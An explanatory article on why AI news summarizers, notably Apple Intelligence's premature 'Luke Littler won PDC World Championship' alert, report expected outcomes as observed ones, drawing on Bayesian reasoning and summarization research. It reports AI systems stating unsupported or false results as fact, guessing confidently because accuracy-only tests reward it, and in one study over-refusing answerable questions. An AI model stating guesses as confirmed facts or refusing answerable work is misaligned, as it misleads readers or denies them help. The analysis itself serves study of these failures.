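# When automated news systems report the expected outcome instead of the observed one

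## What the error is and how to recognize it

News summarizers and chatbots that run on language models sometimes report the likely result of an event as its actual result, when their source reports do not contain that result or give the opposite one. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Apple began adding to its newer phones and computers in late 2024, appears to have made this error on Friday 3 January 2025. One of its features condenses a user's missed notifications into a single message, and that morning a BBC News employee received one that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the feature was summarizing a story about the 17-year-old darts player's victory in Thursday night's semi-final, and the final was still hours away.

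BBC Sport (2025) reported at 22:51 GMT on Thursday that Littler had beaten Stephen Bunting and would play Michael van Gerwen in the final, due to start at 20:00 the next day. At 21:54 on Friday, it reported that Littler had won the final 7–3. The alert was therefore false when Apple's software produced it but had become true by that night, so anyone who checked it against the list of champions on Saturday would have judged it correct.

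These errors are harder to count because some of the premature reports turn out to be correct. Suppose a system always announces the favourite as the winner before the match, and favourites win four times in five. Four-fifths of its premature alerts will then match the result, and complaints will mostly be about the remaining fifth.

The error is to publish an expected outcome as if it had been observed. The *expected outcome* is the result that seemed most likely before anyone had read a report of the event. On Thursday night that was probably a Littler win, since John Part, a former world champion working for Sky Sports, thought he looked "every bit the favourite for the final". The *observed outcome* is the result that a witness, an official record or a reliable report shows to have happened. The final did not have one yet on Friday morning. A *prior* is the probability that a person or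 a program gives to an outcome before considering the evidence at hand. A bookmaker who rates Littler's chances at 70% before the first dart has a prior of 0.7.

Newspapers ran the same risk long before language models, because they write some stories, called *prepared copy*, before the events they describe. For example, a sports desk might write a report of Littler's win before he plays. The report does harm only if someone publishes it before the result is known or after he has lost.

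### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. To write a summary, it takes in the articles or alerts and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each word fragment) is to come next. The software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the summary is complete. This procedure doesn't look up results or mark words as confirmed.

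The probabilities depend on the source text and the model's stored knowledge. *Source text* is what the summarizer is given, in this case three BBC notifications. *Stored knowledge* is what the model learned in training, when its developers adjusted billions of internal numbers until it predicted a very large body of text well. Both feed the same calculation, and a reader of the summary can't tell which of them a given word came from.

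Often the mixture is harmless. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes a summarizer that received an article about a "Mr Juncker" and wrote of "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", correctly adding a title and first name that were not in the article. Cao, Dong and Cheung also checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 news summaries by one model. About 68% followed from the source text, 15.5% did not follow from it but were true, and 14.8% did not follow from it and were false or impossible to confirm. The small remainder misused something that was in the source. The model is long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models, but the near-even split between true additions and false or unconfirmable ones explains why a developer might hesitate to ban additions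 from stored knowledge altogether.

Cao and colleagues also expressed the difference between the two influences mathematically. Let $e$ be a name in a summary, $c$ the rest of the summary, and $S$ the source text. The prior, $P(e \mid c)$, is the probability of the name without the source. The posterior, $P(e \mid c, S)$, is its probability with the source. If the two are nearly equal, the source had little influence on the choice of name. They noticed that many made-up names had low probability, and used both numbers to train a detector of false names. A false report of the expected outcome is hard for such a detector to catch, because the favourite's name is fairly probable with or without a report of the match.

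Chatbots often get their source text by *retrieval*, which means searching for documents that the model can answer from. Fast Company Middle East mentions it among the methods AI companies use to keep models from making up facts. Retrieval would not have helped with Littler, because the notification feature already had the right story.

### Errors that look similar

Within hours of the Littler alert, the same feature sent another false one to users of the BBC's sport app: "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish and had not come out. The BBC thought the alert related to its story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player. According to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence caught spewing false news headlines again*, neither "Rafael" nor "Nadal" occurs in that story. The name therefore probably came from stored knowledge, though this is not certain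 because the summarizer worked from notifications and not from the full article. A prior about which name tends to follow the words "tennis player" may well have contributed too. But the software confused two people rather than reporting an expected outcome, since nobody was expecting Nadal to come out.

A summarizer can also repeat a mistake from its source. If a BBC reporter had wrongly written on Thursday that Littler was champion, an alert repeating the claim would have been false but still a good summary. Researchers therefore separate faithfulness, which is agreement with the source text, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) noted that the field had no consensus on whether a summary must be strictly faithful, and favoured allowing background knowledge when the resulting summary is better and true. Adding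 Juncker's first name on this basis seems fine. The rule is risky for match results, because the added "knowledge" may be only that one player was likely to win.

Openly labelled forecasts are not examples of this error. Part called Littler the favourite, which would have been just as reasonable if Van Gerwen had won, since favourites often lose. An alert reading "Littler favourite to win final" would also have been acceptable.

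Random invention produces scattered errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The guesses scatter because no day of the year is much more likely than another to be a stranger's birthday. Where there is a strong favourite, one would expect wrong answers to cluster on that name. The paper's explanation of why models guess covers both patterns. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

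Tone is not much use for telling any of these from a sound report. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which measured how models express uncertainty, found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but the unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged answers. The study also looked at questions that left out whom or what they were about. Only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions stated the assumption they relied on or pointed out that something was missing.

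### Would the text have been the same?

The question that decides the matter is whether the text would have been the same had the event gone the other way. A real report depends on the event: if Van Gerwen wins on Friday night, the BBC's headline has Van Gerwen's name in it. A text that merely states the expected outcome stays as it was, because the expectation was there before the event. (A forecast stays the same too, so the question is only worth asking of a text that asserts a result.)

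Apple's software produced the Littler alert before the final, so the alert could not have reported an observed outcome. The timing does not explain how the false statement got there, and there are two plausible explanations.

One possible explanation is expectation. Littler was the favourite, and perhaps the model completed the story in the most likely way. It probably wasn't drawing on information about Littler's form, though. Apple (2024) described the model six months before the tournament, and unless the company retrained it in between, the most it could have stored about Littler at this event was his loss in the previous year's final. The expectation may have been more general, since sentences that contain a player's name, a form of "win" and the name of a championship are usually about someone who won the championship.

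Some evidence suggests that Apple's summarizer fills gaps in a text with what is typical. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested it on more than 70,000 short texts about two people in different professions, with a pronoun that could refer to either. A good summary would have kept the ambiguity. In 77% of cases the summary tied the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the choices closely tracked the share of women in each American profession, as one would expect from a prior learned from text about the world.

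AI Forensics' findings are weak evidence about the Littler alert. The test texts were artificial and deliberately ambiguous, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* stresses, while the BBC's story was clear about which match Littler had won. AI Forensics also reached the model through a developer tool that Apple introduced in mid-2025, so it probably tested a later version than the one that produced the January alerts.

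The other explanation is that the error came from shortening alone. An early version of the BBC's report, preserved in News Sniffer's *Apple falsely claims Luke Littler won darts championship*, described the underlying story as Littler "winning the semi-final of the PDC World Championship". Removing "semi-final of the" leaves roughly the false alert, so the error could have occurred without any prediction about who would win the final. The feature had to fit three much longer headlines into one notification, and it got the other two right.

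Apple's engineers had built the summarizer for brevity. Their technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, explains that they took example summaries from a larger model, filtered them by length and format, screened them for whether the source supported the summary, and trained the summarizer on the rest. Apple conceded in 2024 that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Its graders rated 74.9% of notification summaries good and 10.0% poor. A summary could be rated poor for bad grammar as well as for a falsehood, so 10% is not the rate of false alerts. The graders also judged "groundedness", and a summary could fall short on it if details were exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate or made up. The Littler alert falls short by that standard whichever explanation is right.

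Several of the feature's other mistakes reported unexpected outcomes, which a system that erred only towards the likely result would not do. This gives the shortening explanation some support. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, records that the feature turned a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". Another alert claimed that Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, his opponent's running mate, according to The Daily Beast's *Apple Pulls AI-Generated News Alerts After Wacky Headline Screw-Ups*.

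Sometimes both kinds of error appeared in the same summary. In mid-January 2025 the feature condensed a set of Washington Post alerts into a message that included "Pete Hegseth fired" and "Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio confirmed", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. All three were Trump's nominees for high office. Bondi and Rubio were still waiting for the Senate, which later confirmed them, so that part was premature, like the Littler alert. Hegseth had not been fired, and Tangermann points out in *Apple's AI Is Constantly Butchering Huge News Stories* that the story behind the alert said nothing of the kind. The Bondi and Rubio part alone would be good evidence that the feature reported expected outcomes, but the Hegseth error weakens that case.

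The alert about Nadal also contained a correct line about the darts: "Luke Littler faces Michael van Gerwen in PDC World Championship final". So the software did not report Littler as champion every time his name came up. However, it was summarizing different notifications in that alert, and a headline about an upcoming match leaves less room for the mistake than a headline about a win.

Careless shortening seems a simpler explanation than an expectation about who would win the title, but the alert can't confirm it. Littler had won the semi-final and was the favourite for the final, so either explanation would lead to the same six words. A Bunting win on Thursday would have helped tell them apart, because careless shortening would have made him world champion in Friday morning's alert, while an expectation about the title would have made a bigger name more likely. Nobody can rerun that morning's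 summary, because Apple switched off its news summaries two weeks later, as reported in AFP's *Apple sidelines AI news summaries due to errors* (2025), and has since moved on to a third generation of its models. But researchers can change the result in a source text and check whether the summary changes too (a *swapped-outcome test*), and they can repeat this with hundreds of favourites and outsiders.

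## How an expectation can outweigh the evidence

It is often sensible to let an expectation override a piece of evidence. If a friend calls from a noisy arena and seems to be saying that a complete outsider has won the darts, the listener may do well to suspect a bad line. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, gives the right amount of suspicion. With two possible outcomes it is a single multiplication:

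$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds compare the chances of the two outcomes before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if one outcome happened than if the other did.

Suppose that favourites win 80% of finals, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Then a vague report comes in, of a kind that points to the true winner two times in three. Such a report is twice as likely to name the underdog when the underdog has won as when the favourite has. If it does name the underdog, the odds on the favourite become

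$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}$$

and the favourite is still twice as likely to have won. Counting gives the same answer. In 300 finals, favourites win 240, and the reports wrongly name the underdog in 80 of those. Underdogs win the other 60, and the reports correctly name them in 40. So 80 of the 120 reports that name an underdog are wrong.

This depends on how vague the report is. If the favorite had an 80% chance of winning, a report that the underdog won makes the underdog the likelier winner only if such reports are right more than 80% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, recommend thinking of a prior in roughly this way, as the amount of evidence someone would need before adopting a conclusion. If such reports are right 99 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is 99 to 1, and the underdog becomes the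 likelier winner by about 25 to 1. Match reports from established news organizations are surely wrong far less often than one time in five, so Bayes' rule does not justify a summarizer overriding a clear report.

### Why average accuracy hides the fault

After one of these vague reports, the odds on the favourite are 8 to 1 if the report names the favourite and still 2 to 1 if it names the underdog. A system that always names the likelier winner will therefore name the favourite every time. It will be right in 80 of 100 finals and wrong in all 20 upsets. The table compares it with two other systems over 300 finals, a number chosen to avoid fractions.

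| What the system prints | Right | Wrong | No answer | Upsets reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier winner | 240 | 60 | 0 | 0 of 60 |
| Whichever name is in the report | 200 | 100 | 0 | 40 of 60 |
| The likelier winner, but only when more than 75% likely | 160 | 20 | 120 | 0 of 60 |

Anyone who chooses a system by accuracy will choose the one that always names the more likely winner, even though the reports don't affect what it prints.

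Accuracy counts every final equally, but some results are more useful to readers than others. The usual measure of a result's news value is its *surprisal*, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of that result before the match. A win for an 80% favourite has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and an upset has 2.32 bits, about seven times as much. Upsets make up a fifth of the finals but nearly two-thirds of the total surprisal. They are the results most worth reporting, since a reader who knew the favourite could have guessed the others. The system that always names the favourite tells such a reader nothing new, because someone could have written all its output before the first match.

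The fault becomes harder to see as upsets become rarer. If favourites won 95% of the time, a useless system that always reported a win for the favourite would score 95%. To find the problem, a tester has to measure accuracy on upsets separately.

### From "probably won" to "won"

A system can reasonably believe at 2 to 1 that the favourite won, but printing "The favourite won" is a mistake because it implies that somebody saw it happen. "The favourite probably won, although an early report names the underdog" would be accurate. A summarizer could more simply write only that an early report names the underdog, since a summary is supposed to convey the contents of the report. The favourite's record is relevant to who won, but it has little bearing on what is written in a legible report.

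No level of confidence removes this difference. A 99% favourite still hasn't won a match that starts in an hour.

Next-word prediction is one reason why a model might drop the "probably". In Kalai and colleagues' formulation, developers adjust the model during the main stage of training to minimize the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of training text $x$. This average, the text's average surprisal, rewards good probabilities. If the favourite's name comes next in 80% of otherwise identical sentences, the model does best by giving that name a probability of 0.8. A model that gave it a probability of 1 would receive an infinite penalty the first time another name came next.

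The trouble starts when the software turns the probabilities into text, because it has to print one name. If it always takes the most probable word, it prints the favourite every time. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, it prints the underdog one time in five, whoever won. Either way, the text leaves out the 80% probability. Some decoding methods try to reduce the prior's weight at this step. The past tense probably also comes from word probabilities. People write match reports once they know the result, so "won" is a far more common continuation than "probably won".

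Later training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after the main stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. They also warn against blaming every error on word-by-word generation, since people produce one word at a time too. In their analysis, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, however the model generates text.

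Length limits also make a system more likely to report the expected outcome as the observed one. A program that has to save words can easily shorten "Favourite expected to win" to "Favourite wins". There is some evidence that expressions of doubt are the first to be cut. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on a news article one after another, and about half of the hedged wording disappeared in a single retelling. Their instruction set no word limit and asked only for "the important parts", so a notification that must fit on a lock screen would presumably lose more.

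### The incentive to guess

On most tests of language models, a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the example of the vague report that names the underdog, printing the favourite's name would earn two-thirds of a point on average under that scoring.

Developers who choose models by accuracy will tend to choose ones that guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

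They also tried a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to reply if they differed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell, which would discourage developers from adopting the precaution. It would probably do little to prevent false reports of an expected outcome, since both answers would name the favourite.

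The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 3, answering pays only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Take the vague report again. When it names the underdog, the favourite's probability is 2/3, and printing the favourite's name now earns

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1 - \frac{1}{3} \times 3 = -\frac{1}{3}$$

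so *abstention*, saying that the outcome is not known, is better. When the report names the favourite, the probability is 8/9 and an answer earns 5/9 of a point on average. The report now makes a difference to what the system prints. This is the cautious system in the table, and it cuts the number of false results from 60 to 20. It still doesn't report a single upset correctly, because that takes a better report.

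The argument about scoring is convincing for chatbots that answer questions, since developers compare them on these tests, but it applies less directly to summarizers. A habit of guessing could carry over from answering questions to summarizing, though the tests don't show that it does. Experiments that withhold the result from the source text are a better way to find out.

### How far models follow Bayes' rule

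None of this means that a language model multiplies odds. It has no separate store of priors and no step that calculates a likelihood ratio. Griffiths and Kalish add a similar caveat about people. They say that Bayes' rule describes the problem a learner faces and a good solution to it, and that their results apply to any process that comes close to that solution, however it works internally.

Some models come fairly close to following Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how the probabilities that models assign to statements change when evidence appears in the prompt. Among five families of models that had been through only the main stage of training, the larger and more capable models followed the theorem more consistently. But even a model that applied the theorem perfectly could wrongly name the favourite if it treated a clear report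 as a vague one.

Bayes' rule may also not always apply. If a model's probabilities contradict one another, they don't form a belief that evidence could revise, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a model's answers in separate conversations are consistent before comparing them with the rule. Nobody can look up how often a headline with a given wording is wrong, for example, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that for ordinary questions the true likelihood "may not even be well-defined".

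A language model's expectation can outweigh the evidence even when the evidence completely determines the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in these cases, and tested this on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Each encoded message has only one correct decoding, so an ideal reasoner would do equally well on both kinds.

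This still fits the Bayesian picture if GPT-4 decoded unreliably and its expectations about English filled the gaps. On that reading, the evidence on the page was strong but had weakened by the time it affected the output. Something similar could happen to a clear match report. GPT-4 is an old model, and we can infer little about current models from its scores, but the experiment is useful for distinguishing how strong the evidence is from how a model uses it.

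### Summaries of summaries

News often goes through several programs before anyone reads it. One model might condense an agency's report for a website, another might use the website's version to answer a question, and a phone might shorten the answer. If each step has a small bias towards the expected outcome, the biases can add up.

Griffiths and Kalish worked out the theory for people learning a language from one another. The first learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them and then speaks. The next learner hears only that speech and does the same. Each learner applies Bayes' rule and then picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. In a long enough chain, the probability that a learner speaks a given language becomes equal to that language's prior probability, regardless of which language the chain started with.

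This happens because only the first learner sees the original sentences, while every learner applies the prior. If one learner's language is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's will be too, since applying Bayes' rule to data generated from such languages gives back the prior on average. No other distribution is stable in this way, so the chain of learners converges to the prior.

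The result holds only if all learners share the same prior, know how speakers turn a language into sentences, and hear only the previous learner. They must also choose a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, because if they always take the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. Finally, it must be possible to get from any language to any other, so that the chain can't get stuck.

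A newsroom pipeline may break any of these assumptions. For example, its stages may use different models, or a later stage may go back to the original article, so the evidence would still influence the result. It is also unclear whether a model chooses at random in the required way. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling whether a model does this or settles on a single answer. However, the learners may not need to be strictly Bayesian. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners trained by gradual adjustment, as language models are, showed similar dynamics because they too learned imperfectly and then imperfectly reproduced what they had learned. It also describes an experiment in which people passed a relationship between two quantities along a chain. Within four generations, they had converged on a rising straight line,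 whatever relationship the chain began with.

A simple model shows how fast a result might disappear. Suppose that each stage keeps the stated result with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a winner from the 80/20 prior. If the underdog really won, the probability that the text still says so after $n$ stages is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95^n$$

which is 0.82 after five stages and 0.49 after twenty. In the long run it falls to 0.2, the underdog's prior. A true win for the favourite does much better, with a probability of 0.95 after five stages and 0.87 after twenty. The same 5% lapse rate therefore does about four times as much damage to upsets.

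If a stage that lapses always names the favourite instead of drawing at random, a correct report of an upset survives five stages with probability 0.77 and twenty with probability 0.36, and the probability approaches zero as more stages are added. Reports of the favourite winning are never lost. Over many finals, a chain of twenty such stages would still be right 87% of the time, so the fault is again hard to see in average accuracy. The 0.95 chance that a stage does not lapse is an invented figure, and real stages could be much better or worse.

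Experiments with language models confirm that repeated processing changes texts, but they only partly support the idea that it pulls reports towards the likelier outcome. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate BBC news items into another language and back up to 100 times. In one item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined instead, and after fifty, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. The outcome had reversed, but an expectation that buses receive compensation is unlikely to explain this. Accuracy also declined when models only rephrased the items in English.

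Translation through French did much less damage than translation through Thai. A low "temperature", the setting that controls how often the software picks less probable words, also helped. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. In Griffiths and Kalish's terms, the chain may have become stuck, so that a result that survived the first few stages could last indefinitely. This would help if the result was correct, but a wrong result could last just as long.

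In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether models pull text towards particular kinds of content or style. They ran six models for 50 steps from 20 starting texts, and the final texts were more alike than the starting ones. The effect was strongest when the models were told to continue the text, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it without changing the meaning, which is the closest of the tasks to summarizing. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, so they would not have detected a change in who was reported as the winner. They also avoided assuming that models have priors in the way that people do.

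The news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara used is more relevant here. They tracked 26 details, such as names and dates, through 100 retellings of an invented 195-word story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 34% of the details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The city's name always survived, but the council's 6–3 vote survived in only 30% of the chains of retellings. Because the text shrank to about 50 words and stayed on topic, they conclude that the model deleted details rather than replacing them with generic ones.

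That counts against a simple drift towards the expected outcome, at least for this story. The evidence for it is indirect, however, because length and topic would barely change if one name replaced another. Deletion can also make the error more likely, because once one stage has dropped the result, the next has no evidence to counter the expected outcome.

In a separate test with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that cautious texts became more assertive and very assertive ones became less so, until nearly all had the same moderate tone. As a result, a forecast and a confirmed result could end up sounding alike. Readers may not notice the missing facts, because participants rated the retold texts as more credible than the originals even though they recalled fewer facts from the retold versions.

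None of these experiments compared a true upset with a true win for the favourite. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) still cites a theory which predicts that chains of learners drift towards what the learners expect. A good test for news would run two versions of a story through a whole chain, one in which the favourite wins and one in which it loses, and count how often each result is still correct at the end.

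Model-written articles can also return as sources for new ones. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, gave four models a mixture of true and false accounts of twelve facts and asked them for short articles over five rounds. In some runs, the models received articles from the previous round. In others, they received fresh copies of the outside accounts instead. Feeding articles back raised the number that contained the complete false claim from 85 to 92 out of 96, but lowered the number that endorsed it from 22 to 14. The models had mostly attributed the claim to other people, and the next writer could still repeat it.

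One of the facts was that a NASA briefing took place in Washington. The false accounts put it in Houston, perhaps the more expected place because mission control is there. When old articles were fed back in, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, compared with six of eight when they were not. But the models' sources had included "Houston" all along, so this difference can't show that expectation played a part.

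Several articles derived from one report may also look like independent evidence. Three independent vague reports naming the favourite would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, but one such report and two rewrites of it justify only 8 to 1. Copying can also mislead readers in favour of the underdog. Three independent reports naming the underdog would make the underdog the likelier winner by 2 to 1, but one report and two rewrites should leave the favourite ahead by 2 to 1. Liu suggests that retrieval systems record which articles derive from which, so that rewrites don't count as separate confirmations.

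## When the source does not give the outcome

Even with a complete source, current models write some claims that the source does not support. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of five kinds of material, including groups of English news articles, with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Four automatic checkers split each summary into single claims and, in one version of the test, looked for support only in the source. On the news articles, the models averaged between 0.737 and 0.763, where 1 means the source supported every claim. The human summaries averaged 0.816.

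These figures don't measure how often summaries report a false result, because most claims in a summary have nothing to do with who won. The human writers also lost almost a fifth of the marks, so some of the shortfall probably comes from strict or mistaken checkers. Still, the rate of unsupported claims is already well above zero before an experiment removes any evidence.

The models outscored the human writers on only one of the five kinds of material, research papers rewritten for the general public, where the models scored between 0.724 and 0.752 and the humans 0.689. Liu and colleagues think this is because people who explain science to lay readers add background that is true but absent from the paper, much like Juncker's first name. The instructions for these summaries invited such explanations, while those for the other four kinds forbade additions. When the checkers could also search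 the web, the human score recovered.

You therefore can't distinguish a helpful addition from an invention by checking against the source alone. For match results, though, this is still the safer of the two checks. Comparing the Littler alert with the BBC's semi-final story would have revealed the mistake on any day, even after Littler had won the final.

Neither check catches a summary that leaves the result out, since an omission gives the checker no claim to examine. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a method for detecting omissions that replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much the probability of the summary changes. The change should be larger if the summary contains that fact. Across four models, a summary with the fact showed the larger change in 76% to 83% of comparisons with summaries that omitted it. But rewording the source without changing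 its meaning made the method much less reliable. A swapped-outcome test that measures probabilities should therefore include such rewordings as a control.

### Documents that lack the answer

When a document omits the result, nothing in it contradicts the model's expectation. The best-known experiment on this is in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer to the question. Relevant documents can still be insufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what causes 404 errors is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory, CERN.

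People labelled 115 pairs of questions and documents and judged the documents insufficient in 52 of them. The table shows how many of those 52 questions each of five models got wrong, declined to answer or got right.

| Model | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
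| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |

Every model declined to answer at least half the time but also gave a fair number of wrong answers. Missing evidence was not the only cause, since the same models got 3% to 25% of questions wrong when the documents were sufficient. The ranking is of little use today because the sample is small (one answer changes a score by about two percentage points) and the models date from 2024.

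More troubling for news, having documents can make a model less willing to decline. On a question set that includes many questions with changing answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every time without documents but only 18.6% of the time with them. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the second figure covers only the questions with insufficient documents, which may be harder. Still, Rashtchian and Juan suspect that additional material makes a model more confident even when the material doesn't contain the answer. A preview of a darts final is an example, since it mentions both players and the title many times but was written before the result was known.

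Joren and colleagues did not measure whether the wrong answers were the most likely ones, but there is a hint of this in the right answers. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the documents were insufficient. Stored knowledge seems to explain most of this, but some answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions and others were sensible inferences. In one case, the documents described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. Filling the gap with what is typical worked there, but if a source on a final left out the score, the same habit would presumably lead a model to report that the favourite won.

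The evidence so far concerns question answering, but Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested summaries in *From Single to Multi*. They gave models 250 sets of news articles or conversations and asked for a summary of what each set said about a related topic that it never discussed. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 did so for 71% of the news sets, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 21% of the conversations. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway in up to 44% of cases. Models generally became less likely to decline as the number of documents grew.

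These models are now several generations old, and the study provides little detail about what they invented. Belem and colleagues inspected more than 700 individual points by hand, but these came from ordinary summaries of topics that the documents covered. In the news summaries, most errors were vague, redundant or off-topic points, and fewer than one in ten were fabrications. If the summaries of missing topics were similar, they were mostly padding, which does not report an outcome.

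Some sources hint at the result without giving it. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a summary's stating something that the source only suggests. Suppose a live blog mentions champagne in the favourite's dressing room but gives no final score. A summary saying that the favourite won would probably be true, and a reader of the blog might well conclude the same. But the blog didn't report a win, and the champagne could have been for a birthday.

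### How often newer models decline

A model usually declines to answer when it has no evidence and clear instructions to decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave models 100 questions without source text and told them to abstain if they lacked evidence. GPT-4o abstained every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 62% of the time.

Models do less well when they have source text but it is defective. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that models could answer from the accompanying text and changed the question or the text so that an answer was no longer justified, for example by removing a chief executive's name or giving two different revenue figures. They tested more than 30 model versions. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, refusing correctly 73% of the time. With several documents, it refused correctly only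 36% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47%.

These figures overstate the problem for news, because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it often gave the wrong reason. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Models spotted plainly missing information more easily than any other defect, which is encouraging because a match report without a score has this defect. Some of this success may be accidental, since models also tended to label other problems as missing information.

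Newer models are not always more cautious. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical questions where the correct answer was unavailable and the options included "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. Extra reasoning doesn't obviously help either. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, a larger reasoning allowance improved Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals by less than one percentage point. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models often leave this out of their answers.

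A single abstention rate can be misleading, as the most recent comparison shows. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had one version with the correct answer among the options and another with a false answer in its place, and models could abstain on both. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a false one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average.

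The increase was largest for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. For the other six models, it was too small to distinguish from chance. A model that abstains often may therefore just be cautious about everything, and a newsroom that tested it only on reports without scores would overrate its ability to notice that a score is missing. The test is also less relevant to summaries because the models never saw the research papers, so a model that didn't know the answer had good reason to abstain in both versions.

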